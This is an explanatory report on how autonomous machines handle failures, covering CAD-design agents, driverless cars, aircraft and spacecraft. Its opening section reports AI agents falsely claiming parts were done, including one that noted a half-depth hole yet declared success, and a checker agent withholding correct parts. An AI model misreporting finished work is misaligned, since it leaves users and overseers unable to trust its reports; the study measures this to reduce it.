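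A failure counted as silent when the code produced a valid solid and the agent claimed to be done, but the part broke at least one requirement. Four models each attempted 13 tasks three times in each of three set-ups, making 156 attempts per set-up. In the simplest set-up, the agent wrote its code once and received no feedback. In the second, the agent received measurements and could revise its code, and the software accepted its claim to be done only after the agent had seen measurements of the final version. The third divided the work among a planner, a coder and a checker, all using the same model.

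The table gives the number of attempts of each kind. Some counts follow from the published percentages.

| Set-up | Correct parts | Claims of completion | False claims | Silent failures | Correct parts not claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no feedback | 100 | 153 | 55 | 22 | 2 |
| Measurement before the claim | 121 | 126 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Separate checker | 96 | 89 | 4 | 4 | 11 |

Without feedback, 14.1% of attempts were silent failures. In another 33 attempts, the agent claimed completion although its code had produced no valid solid, which an engineer would notice at once. Requiring a measurement cut silent failures to 3.2%, and the agent withheld no correct parts. The checker missed about as few failures but withheld 11 of the 96 correct parts.

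The rule about when a claim of completion counts also mattered. In a further test, agents received the same measurements but could change the code and claim completion in the same message, so they had never seen the final part measured. Silent failures rose from 5 to 14, and the share of claims that were correct fell from 96% to 68%. The rise in silent failures could be due to chance (p = 0.056), but the drop in correct claims is much too large for chance to explain. One limitation is that two of the four models ran this test three months after the original.

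Measurements also made stated confidence more useful. The average calibration gap fell from 0.32 without feedback to 0.09 with the measurement rule. Three of the four models became better at giving correct parts higher confidence than faulty ones. The stated confidence of the fourth, Qwen3.7-Max, was 100% whatever the result, although few of its claims were false.

An agent can measure a fault and still declare the task done. DeepSeek V3.2 designed a bushing, a short sleeve, with a hole 15 millimetres deep instead of the required 30. The software reported the depth, and the agent's final message mentioned that the hole was half the required length, but ended by declaring the part done, with 60% confidence.

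These rates come from a small set of tasks, and the specification for one part, an L-shaped bracket, had two reasonable readings. The bracket accounted for 13 of the 31 silent failures in the table. Without it, the rates are 11.1% with no feedback and 1.4% with the measurement rule, so the rule's benefit doesn't depend on that task. The rule requires more computing, since the models processed about 13 times as much input text and generated about twice as much output.

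The same rule should help on websites, where an agent would reload the order page before reporting a return. Yin and colleagues recommend this kind of check but did not test it as a remedy. It works only if the agent sees the real record when it checks. One of their alterations makes a site send out-of-date information, so an agent that checks through the same browser could get a wrong answer twice.

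Someone also has to decide what to measure. Prompted by a review, Rodrigues and colleagues added stricter checks to their grader and regraded 519 stored attempts. The new checks exposed 17 silent failures that the original ones had passed. In one, the agent had designed a plate 8 millimetres thick with four holes that were supposed to go all the way through. The holes were only 5 millimetres deep, and the original grader had never measured their depth.

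## What can a machine do once it knows something is wrong?

An agent that learns it has drawn a hole too shallow can redraw the part and loses only computing time. But a car whose laser scanner fails at 30 miles per hour travels another 13 metres for every second its software spends working out a response. Engineers therefore prepare most fallbacks in advance, so the machine only has to pick one from a short list.

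### The available fallbacks

The simplest fallback is to stop. A delivery robot with a failing motor can stand at the side of the path until somebody collects it. If stopping is impossible, the machine may be able to wait in a protected state, as a spacecraft does when it turns its solar panels towards the Sun and switches off its instruments. A machine can also continue with reduced function, for example by driving more slowly after losing a camera, or hand control to a simpler program that engineers have checked more thoroughly. It can also ask a person for help, but it usually needs another fallback as well, because it must do something safe until the answer comes, and remote staff may be slow to reply when many vehicles call at once.

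Cruise (2024), then General Motors' robotaxi company, ranked its cars' fallbacks in five "degraded states". In the mildest, a car with a harmless malfunction kept working until the end of its shift. With a somewhat more serious problem, it finished its current trip under stricter driving limits and returned to base. If the malfunction put its driving at risk, it pulled over and waited for staff. If the main driving system partly failed, a secondary system slowed the car gradually while steering it away from places such as junctions. If the main system failed completely, the car stopped quickly in its lane.

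The car in the worst condition stops in the worst place because it can no longer drive reliably enough to reach a better one.

A machine can also share control with a person. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) describes a driverless parcel van with four modes: full autonomy, limited autonomy, manual driving (which can be remote) and an emergency stop. An onboard monitor calculates a zone ahead of the van from its speed and steering, and counts the laser reflections from inside that zone. Too many reflections mean an obstacle, and the monitor switches the van to a safer mode. It also does this when the camera image loses sharpness, which could mean a leaf on the lens or nightfall.

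The monitor doesn't need to distinguish between a leaf and nightfall, because the van can't rely on its camera in either case. The researchers tried the method in a laboratory and on a test track. They treat every such violation as critical and leave milder failures to later work, so the design doesn't yet show how a machine should match its response to how serious a problem is.

### When stopping is worth it

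A machine should stop when the chance of failure multiplied by its cost exceeds the cost of stopping:

$$p \, C_{\text{fail}} > C_{\text{stop}}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C_{\text{stop}}}{C_{\text{fail}}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that carrying on leads to failure, $C_{\text{fail}}$ is the cost of that failure, and $C_{\text{stop}}$ is the cost of stopping, including any danger it creates.

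Suppose one of a car's cameras starts to cut out, and finishing the 20-minute trip would carry a 0.5% chance of a serious crash. If a serious crash counts as a loss of 1,000 units, and a stop on the road shoulder as a loss of 1 unit for the delay and the recovery truck, then carrying on loses 5 units on average. A car already on the shoulder should therefore stay there, as it should whenever the chance of a serious crash is above 0.1%.

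In a live traffic lane, another driver may run into the stationary car. If the chance of a serious collision is 2%, the expected loss from stopping there is 1 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 21 units. The threshold for stopping rises to 2.1%, so the car should keep moving, but it still shouldn't finish the trip. If the shoulder is half a minute away and the trip's risk is spread evenly over its 20 minutes, driving there adds 0.125 units of expected loss. Pulling over then has an expected loss of 1.125 units, far less than stopping in the lane or finishing the trip.

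If all the cameras fail, stopping in the lane becomes the better choice. Assuming a 10% chance of a serious crash during the half-minute drive to the shoulder, the expected harm is about 101 units for reaching the shoulder and 21 for stopping in the lane. Cruise's rule for a total loss of the main system fits this case.

These figures for harm are invented, and in practice the harms fall on different people. A blocked lane delays other drivers and embarrasses the company, while a crash may injure somebody who never chose to ride in the car. The rule also needs a value for $p$, which depends on what has gone wrong. Pulling over does little harm after a camera fault but could be disastrous if somebody is lying in front of the wheels.

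### Handing over to a simpler controller

In an unforeseen situation, there may be no sound way to estimate $p$. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, does not need that estimate. It pairs a complex controller, which performs well but which nobody can prove is safe, with a simple one that performs less well. Engineers can prove that the simple controller keeps the system safe if it takes over in time.

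The simple controller must take over while it can still recover the system, so engineers work out the set of states from which it can. At every check, a switching program calculates whether the complex controller could take the system out of this set before the next check. If it could, the simple controller takes over; otherwise, the complex controller keeps running.

Suppose the delivery robot is heading straight for the edge of the riverbank at 1.5 metres per second, and its simple controller does nothing but brake, at 1 metre per second squared. Stopping from this speed takes $v^2/2b$, or about 1.13 metres, where $v$ is the speed and $b$ the braking. But the switch checks only ten times a second, and the complex controller might accelerate in between. Allowing for this, the shortest safe distance is

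$$d_{\min} = v\,\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}a\,\Delta^2 + \frac{(v + a\,\Delta)^2}{2b}$$

where $\Delta$ is the time between checks and $a$ is the robot's greatest acceleration. With $\Delta = 0.1$ seconds and $a = 1$ metre per second squared, this gives 0.15 + 0.005 + 1.28, or about 1.44 metres. If the engineers had used 1.13 metres, a robot 1.2 metres from the edge would have passed the check. A tenth of a second later it could have been 1.05 metres away and needed 1.28 metres to stop.

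Braking is the right response whether the robot is heading for the river because of a bug, a gap in the training data or a reflection in a puddle, so the switch doesn't have to identify the cause. This makes Simplex one of the few methods that can guarantee a safe response to an unforeseen failure, as long as the failure is in the complex controller.

The guarantee doesn't cover errors in the measured distance or the assumed braking strength. If wet leaves halve the braking, the robot needs about 2.7 metres to stop, and a switch set at 1.44 metres acts too late. Engineers could always assume slippery ground, but the simple controller would then interrupt many harmless turns near the water. Both controllers also usually depend on the same sensors, so a simple backup would not have saved Hakuto-R, whose altitude estimate was wrong by 5 kilometres.

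### Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

The F-16 fighter has a system that works on much the same principle, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes this Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the company developed with the US Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA. The system is meant for undamaged aircraft that pilots are about to fly into the ground. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force figures that the company cites.

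The software compares the jet's position, velocity and performance with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it waits until the last moment when escape is still possible, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

A rough calculation shows how late this moment is. Suppose a jet dives at 200 metres per second, at an angle of 45 degrees, towards flat ground. If rolling upright takes two seconds, the height it needs is approximately

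$$h = v \sin\gamma \; t_{\text{roll}} + \frac{v^2}{(n-1)\,g}\,(1 - \cos\gamma)$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\gamma$ the dive angle, $t_{\text{roll}}$ the time for the roll, $n$ the strength of the pull in multiples of $g$, and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. The first term is the height lost during the roll, about 283 metres. The second is the height lost while the jet curves out of the dive, about 299 metres. The total is about 580 metres. At 600 metres, the system could therefore wait roughly an eighth of a second longer.

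Waiting this long keeps false alarms down. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, requires the system to prevent ground collisions, but also says it should activate only when it must. Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose. A system that pulled up early would spoil their manoeuvres and give them a good reason to switch it off.

The system doesn't determine whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else. Lockheed Martin describes a training flight in which a student passed out during a high-speed turn or similar manoeuvre and the jet headed for the ground. The software rolled the jet upright as the student came round and helped it pull up. Popular Science reports that two more F-16 pilots lost consciousness over Nevada in January and July 2020, and that the Air Force credits the system with saving both.

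Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved since the automatic ground collision avoidance system entered service in late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, perhaps because it stopped counting at a different date. The laboratory also claims the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. Both organisations helped to develop the system, and a count of saves leaves out the crashes it failed to prevent and its unnecessary pull-ups. The saves are convincing, though, because an unconscious pilot in a dive has almost no other way to survive. The Air Force is still extending the system, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

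It succeeds in large part because pulling up is nearly always right for a working aircraft about to hit the ground, and because terrain changes so slowly that engineers can store maps of it in advance. No single manoeuvre is as reliably safe for a car.

### Waiting in space and landing on the Moon

A spacecraft between planets can usually wait safely for help. When its software detects a serious fault, the craft enters safe mode. It shuts down its instruments, keeps its solar panels (if it has any) facing the Sun, points an antenna at Earth and waits for instructions. Engineers can then take hours or days to find the cause.

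On 4 July 2015, ten days before its Pluto flyby, NASA's New Horizons probe switched to its backup computer and entered safe mode. Its main computer had become overloaded while compressing data and storing the flyby commands at the same time. Radio signals took about four and a half hours each way, but the team restored normal operations by 7 July, and the craft lost only some early observations.

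During the flyby itself, the same response would have ruined the mission, because the probe could not turn round and try again. Engineers had programmed it to recover from a fault during that period and rejoin its schedule without waiting for instructions from Earth.

A landing craft has even less freedom to wait, because it is burning fuel and gravity is pulling it down. On 20 July 1969, Apollo 11's lunar module was about five minutes into its final descent when its guidance computer also became overloaded. The computer displayed alarm 1202, which meant it had no room for another job. Four more alarms of this kind followed before the landing.

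The cause was an electrical mismatch that made the rendezvous radar, which the crew did not need for landing, send the computer a stream of meaningless signals. Counting them used up processing time. In round numbers, if the landing jobs took 90% of the computer's time and counting the radar signals took another 15%, the total demand would be 105%. The computer started a new round of guidance calculations every two seconds, so each round would leave a tenth of a second of work unfinished. The leftover jobs would accumulate until they filled the memory set aside for them.

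The programmers had prepared for an overload without knowing what might cause it. When the computer ran out of room, it restarted, cleared its list of jobs and resumed only those marked as essential, from points it had recorded shortly before. It kept steering the module and controlling the engine, but dropped work such as a display that Buzz Aldrin had requested, and mission control offered to watch the altitude figures for him.

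The computer could safely drop work because people had decided before the flight which jobs mattered most, and those jobs fitted within its capacity. If the essential jobs alone had needed 105% of its time, each restart would only have delayed the next overload.

The restarts left flight controllers to decide whether the crew should continue. In a simulation shortly before the mission, they had called off a landing over a similar alarm when they could have gone on. Jack Garman, an engineer who supported them, then listed which alarms were tolerable. When the real alarm came, he and the guidance officer, Steve Bales, judged that the landing could continue as long as the alarms didn't become constant.

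New Horizons and Apollo 11 both had overloaded computers, but New Horizons could wait with little loss, while Apollo 11 could not wait at all. A road vehicle can go from one situation to the other within a minute, as it moves from a kerb to the middle of a junction.

### What a minimal risk condition promises

Under SAE International's definition, a minimal risk condition only has to be a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the risk need not be as low as possible, despite the name. A car stopped on a shoulder and one stopped in a fast lane can both meet the definition.

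The definition also describes where the vehicle ends up, but much of the danger may lie in getting there. Cruise designed its cars to move out of traffic after many kinds of trouble, including some collisions. Its collision software chose between pulling over and staying put based on what the car had hit, which side of the car made contact, and how severe the impact seemed.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

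At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing the road on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash for Cruise from the car's video and sensor data. The table combines Exponent's findings with speeds that Koopman read from its graphs. Times are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car touched the woman.

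| Time | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She pauses in front of the Nissan | about 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, when the car is 6.55 metres from the point where it will hit her | 18.4 mph |
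| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and a slight turn to the right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her, and the software registers a side impact | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, with the woman underneath | up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | Her resistance to the movement triggers traction control | moving |
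| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation puts the car into a degraded state | slowing |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on | 0 |

The woman was seriously injured but survived. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so the car responded as programmed to the information it had, which was wrong on two points.

The software first got the woman's position wrong. It used the object's last tracked position to decide which side of the car had been hit. She was lying so low and so close that the laser scanners could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the software classed a side impact as less severe and was designed to respond by pulling over into the outermost lane.

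The car was already in that lane, but its map had the wrong label for the lane's edge, so the software didn't accept the place where the car had stopped. If either fact had been recorded correctly, the car should have stayed where it was.

The software had also lost track of the woman as a pedestrian, but Exponent concludes that this did not affect the decision to move. After a collision, Cruise's software treated any object that was not a vehicle as a person, so its own rules counted this impact as a collision with a person when the car pulled over.

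The car stopped because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the growing mismatch put the car into a degraded state. This check had nothing to do with pedestrians and took about four seconds of dragging to trigger. Like the delivery robot's comparison of wheel speed with progress, it detected a symptom without identifying the cause. Without it, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet, according to Koopman.

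Exponent describes the response to the wheel mismatch as an immediate stop. Koopman argues that it was gradual, and the timing supports him. The car had braked at 0.44 g on average after hitting the woman. At that rate, it could have stopped from its top speed of 7.7 mph in about 0.8 seconds, but it took three. Nothing in the car's data identified a person underneath, so the software had no basis for braking harder.

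### Could the car have done better?

Exponent thinks the Cruise car's first impact with the pedestrian may have been unavoidable. It estimates that a driver needs 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, plus more than a second to brake. Even a driver who started reacting when the Nissan struck her, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, would probably have hit her. The Cruise car could have avoided her only by braking at the instant she landed in its lane.

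Koopman is more critical of the car's behaviour. The car accelerated while the woman was crossing in front of it because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. It then tracked her as she stood in the Nissan's path, but did not account for the possibility that the Nissan would hit her. The car began to brake about half a second after she landed in its lane, and Exponent agrees that earlier braking could have made the impact less severe.

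After the collision, the Cruise car waited a twentieth of a second before driving on. Exponent writes that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman recommends that a car stay still after a collision until it has established where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath it, and that it wait for a remote assistant before moving.

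The stopping rule supports this advice. With the earlier figures, staying in the lane has an expected loss of 21 units, while pulling over has an expected loss of 1 unit plus 1,000 times the chance that a person is under the car. Pulling over is better only if that chance is below 2%, and a system that has just hit something it can't identify has no basis for assuming the chance is that low. Most of the 21 units come from standing in traffic for a long time, so the loss from staying would be smaller if the wait for help were short.

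It is unclear how much the wait would have helped. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already dragging the woman. According to notes from the company's own interviews, one of them had seen her thrown onto the bonnet and could hear the bumps. Outside investigators could not confirm this, and the remote team first described the crash to colleagues as a "minor collision". But waiting for even a distracted assistant would have delayed the pull-over. Emergency workers reached the scene within about eight minutes and asked for the car to stay where it was.

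Koopman suggests that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move off quickly. If so, the company reduced unnecessary stops but made it more likely that a car would move when it should stay stopped. A fallback that acts on a wrong diagnosis is a second failure, and it can do more harm than the first. Here the car had already stopped in an acceptable place, but it then dragged an injured woman along the road during a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk.

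Smith notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the published version of Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted and that the firm is known for working with defendants. Koopman advises readers to assume that the analysis presents Cruise as favourably as possible. Its findings about the pull-over are still credible, because they count against Cruise, which paid for the analysis.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company recalled 950 vehicle systems for a software update that would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. Cruise traced the defect to its collision detection, which could make the car pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. It is unclear from the report whether the update detects such people better or makes the car more reluctant to move. This matters for unforeseen collisions because better detection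 of people on the ground would not help, for example, a cyclist caught on the side of the car, whereas a general reluctance to move might protect both.

Cruise estimated from past driving data and simulations that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles when the crash happened. The chance of at least one such crash in five million miles would be about 39% if the true rate were one in 10 million miles, and about 5% if it were one in 100 million. The crash therefore fits the higher rate better, though a single crash can't show which rate is closer to the truth.

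## What have driverless taxis done in situations they were not prepared for?

The Cruise crash began with one car's wrong diagnosis. But a robotaxi company runs the same software on its whole fleet, so a situation that one car can't handle can make hundreds fail on the same afternoon. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had more than 4,000 robotaxis in 15 American cities by late 2026. It provided about 500,000 paid trips a week, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company.

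Some of Waymo's cars have detected a problem and stopped, blocking the road. Others have detected a problem but driven on, and some have missed the problem. Most of these situations were foreseeable, since power cuts, floods and roadworks happen in every large city. The designers had usually prepared for the general problem, but not for its scale or the exact form it took.

### The San Francisco blackout

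On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area. The cars were supposed to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, but a car would sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee before going. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages.

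Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars sent confirmation requests at once that the staff fell behind, and some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed. The company does not say how many requests there were or how long the cars waited.

According to city records reported by GSMinfo, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times that day. That is about one long stop for every four or five dark signals crossed, although ordinary congestion may have caused some of the stops. People had to move about 60 cars manually. Seven cars blocked a road at Alamo Square, one held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and a fire crew heading to the burning substation lost several minutes clearing a car from its path.

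During power outages in San Francisco, emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line. Mayor Daniel Lurie was also texting the company's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, and told her at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire engine on Grant Avenue, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., but the texts suggest that the mayor did not learn this until 8:24 p.m., when Mawakana wrote that all the locations were clear.

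The cars that asked for help had detected a situation they were unsure of, held back and told someone, which is much of what a machine should do in trouble. But many of them waited in the road, and nobody answered them quickly enough.

### When requests outnumber the staff

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such a system can be overloaded. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and its remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car requests help once every 80 minutes of driving, so the fleet sends 10 requests a minute and the staff are idle half the time. In a blackout, each car requests help once every 20 minutes, so the fleet sends 40 requests a minute and the number of waiting cars starts to grow by 20 a minute.

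The growth slows down because a waiting car sends no new requests. With $N$ cars in the fleet and $Q$ of them waiting, the remaining $N - Q$ cars each send one request per $T$ minutes of driving. The backlog stops growing when these requests match the number $\mu$ that the staff can answer per minute:

$$\frac{N - Q}{T} = \mu, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Q = N - \mu T$$

In the blackout, $Q = 800 - 20 \times 20 = 400$, so half the fleet is standing still and each car waits $400/20 = 20$ minutes for an answer. The backlog grows quickly towards 400, with about 250 cars waiting after the first 20 minutes. The table applies the same formula to other cases.

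| Situation | Driving time between requests | Answers per minute | Cars waiting | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 80 minutes | 20 | Almost none | Very short |
| Blackout | 20 minutes | 20 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| Blackout, with 50% more staff | 20 minutes | 30 | 200 | About 7 minutes |
| Blackout, with cars that ask less often | 50 minutes | 20 | Almost none | Short |
| Blackout, with no phone network | 20 minutes | 0 | Eventually all 800 | Until the network returns |

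Waymo's main remedy resembles the case in the fourth row of the table. The company began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions where the signals had lost power "more decisively". Whether this makes the cars less safe depends on how often staff used to tell a car not to go. If they nearly always approved, most of the requests were false alarms and Waymo loses little by dropping them. Waymo's account does not include that figure.

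A real jam can be worse than the formula predicts, because stopped cars block moving ones. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the second car in a line requests help first, answering it achieves nothing until the car in front moves, so staff may need to answer requests out of order. Smith speculates that robotaxi companies in general lack good systems for prioritising requests when there are too many.

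Waymo's critics worry most about the last row of the table. In a Reuters report carried by the Cyprus Mail, Philip Koopman called the blackout "just a shot across the bow" and said an earthquake would have been a real problem. He wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxis can handle one. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, said the federal government should regulate remote operations and ensure companies have backup staff for a catastrophic failure. Both want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size.

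Waymo replied with a list of planned changes, including the power-cut information, better emergency procedures and more training for firefighters and police. These measures address the failure that occurred, but they are not the proof Koopman asked for, because an earthquake might block roads and cut communications as well as knock out traffic lights. In the example, if the phone network failed and the cars still required confirmation, about 500 of the 800 would be waiting after 20 minutes.

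### Stops that are safe for one car but not for a fleet

A car that stops in a street on an ordinary day delays other drivers, who go round it or take another road. Suppose a hospital has three approach roads, and stopped robotaxis block each one independently 2% of the time. The probability that all three are blocked at once is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. If a blackout raises the figure for each road to 30%, that probability rises to 0.3³, or 2.7%. A 15-fold increase in blockages on each road therefore makes an ambulance more than 3,000 times as likely to find all three blocked.

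In the stopping rule, the harm from stopping depends on how many other cars have stopped nearby, and every car in the fleet is likely to reach the same decision at the same time. A car's software cannot account for this if it calculates only the effect of its own stop. This is another common-cause failure, in which the fallback itself fails. Smith suggests that fixing it may be difficult for companies that treat each car as independent rather than part of a larger system.

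Smith also doubts that such cars deserve their Level 4 classification. SAE International defines Level 4 vehicles as able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while Level 3 vehicles need a person who is ready to take over. Smith says a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for advice, in a way that a human driver would not, arguably belongs in Level 3. For four years he has pushed for a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

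On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped in Wuhan, China. The police blamed a "system malfunction" without giving details, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. The system had at least detected that something was wrong, since one passenger's screen showed a message about a driving-system malfunction and said staff would arrive in five minutes. Nobody came, so the passenger pressed the emergency button and eventually climbed out alone.

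Other passengers were afraid to get out because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Nobody was hurt. The five-minute estimate may be realistic when one car breaks down, but few companies would have enough staff to reach 100 cars in that time. The police statement came from a preliminary investigation, so it does not establish whether the cars could have pulled over before stopping.

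San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026 caused a third mass stoppage. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that dozens of Waymo's cars got stuck in heavy traffic leaving the Presidio, a large park, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. Witnesses saw some cars stand still for as long as 20 minutes, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). Employees and firefighters needed several hours to reach and remove the cars.

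A low battery is about the easiest problem for a machine to detect, but the warning is useful only if the car can still get to a charger. Cars stuck in the jam could not, and each one that ran out of power made it harder for the next to leave. Trock also reports that two Waymo cars drove over burning fireworks in the road that same night and caught fire. One was carrying a passenger, who got out unharmed.

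*Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Lurie contacted the state afterwards about what could be done. According to GSMinfo, the city now uses geofences, virtual boundaries on the cars' maps, to keep robotaxis away from large events. Geofences prevent this kind of jam without any improvement in the cars, but only if someone knows about the event in advance.

### Cars that detected a problem and drove on

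Waymo issued a recall in May 2026 over how its driverless taxis handled flooded roads. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which the company filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, describes an incident on 20 April. An empty car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going.

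This was probably the car that floodwater washed off a road in San Antonio, an incident described in Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). The car had detected the water, but its response was too weak. According to the filing, Waymo's cars might slow but not stop when they detected such water on faster roads. The filing gives no reason for treating faster roads differently. One possible reason is that a sudden stop on a fast road risks a rear-end collision, so the designers may have set a higher threshold for stopping there.

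Waymo's first remedy was to use weather information and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. This shrank the cars' operational design domain and didn't require them to judge water any better. Texas Public Radio reports that by October Waymo said it had fixed the problems. The following month it had to pause its San Francisco service because cars were stopping at flooded streets.

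In other cases, the car stopped correctly but moved off too soon. American drivers must wait behind a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because some would stop or begin to stop for a school bus, then set off again before it had finished (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations, at least five of them after Waymo told the district about a fix.

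In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, and most of the violations it is examining happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

A crash on 8 May 2026 shows how a car can move off when it can no longer detect its reason for stopping. A police officer directing traffic at a junction with other officers waved a Waymo to a halt. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises the company's filing, passing traffic then hid the officer from the car. The junction looked clear, so the car rolled forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. A federal crash report, reposted as Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, is probably about the same event. It places the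 crash in Austin and records a speed of 8 mph and no reported injuries.

A driver who can no longer see the officer normally still remembers the instruction to stop. Software could do the same by storing the reason for each stop and staying put until it detects clear evidence that the reason has gone, such as a wave from the officer or a school bus folding its stop arm. The car could block the junction if that signal never comes, for example because the officer has left, and would then need to call a person for help.

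### Driving into construction zones

Waymo began offering freeway trips in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars drove past signs closing a freeway ramp in Phoenix and into a construction zone. Its cars entered construction zones five more times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

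Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo from San Mateo to San Francisco that month. Slade told CBS News that he saw construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and that the car "sped up" (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway for a residential area.

The recall covered all 3,871 of the vehicles able to drive on freeways without a driver. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software did not recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. If a car does not recognise the zone, nothing prompts it to slow down or ask for help. Better detection would not fix the second fault, because the car has already recognised the zone and wrongly ranked another hazard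 above it. The filing does not specify how many of the cars had each fault or what the other hazards were.

Waymo's remedy addressed both. According to the amended filing that NHTSA received on 2 July, new software recognised construction zones better, gave them a higher priority, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. The last change is useful because it doesn't require certainty. A false alarm only slows the car for a while, so engineers can set the threshold for slowing much lower than the threshold for leaving the road. However, a slow car on a fast freeway is also a hazard. The company also improved its advance information about planned roadworks.

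Waymo's cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and the company added freeway trips in Austin in September. On 5 November, three cars drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to get past a police "traffic break" on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, a patrol car with flashing lights weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that somebody can clear debris or an accident ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

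Hogan recalls being confused when he first encountered a traffic break, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car. He did not need to know the name of the manoeuvre to understand that he probably should not overtake a police car swerving across the road with its lights on. The Waymo apparently either had no such rule of caution or had one that other considerations outweighed.

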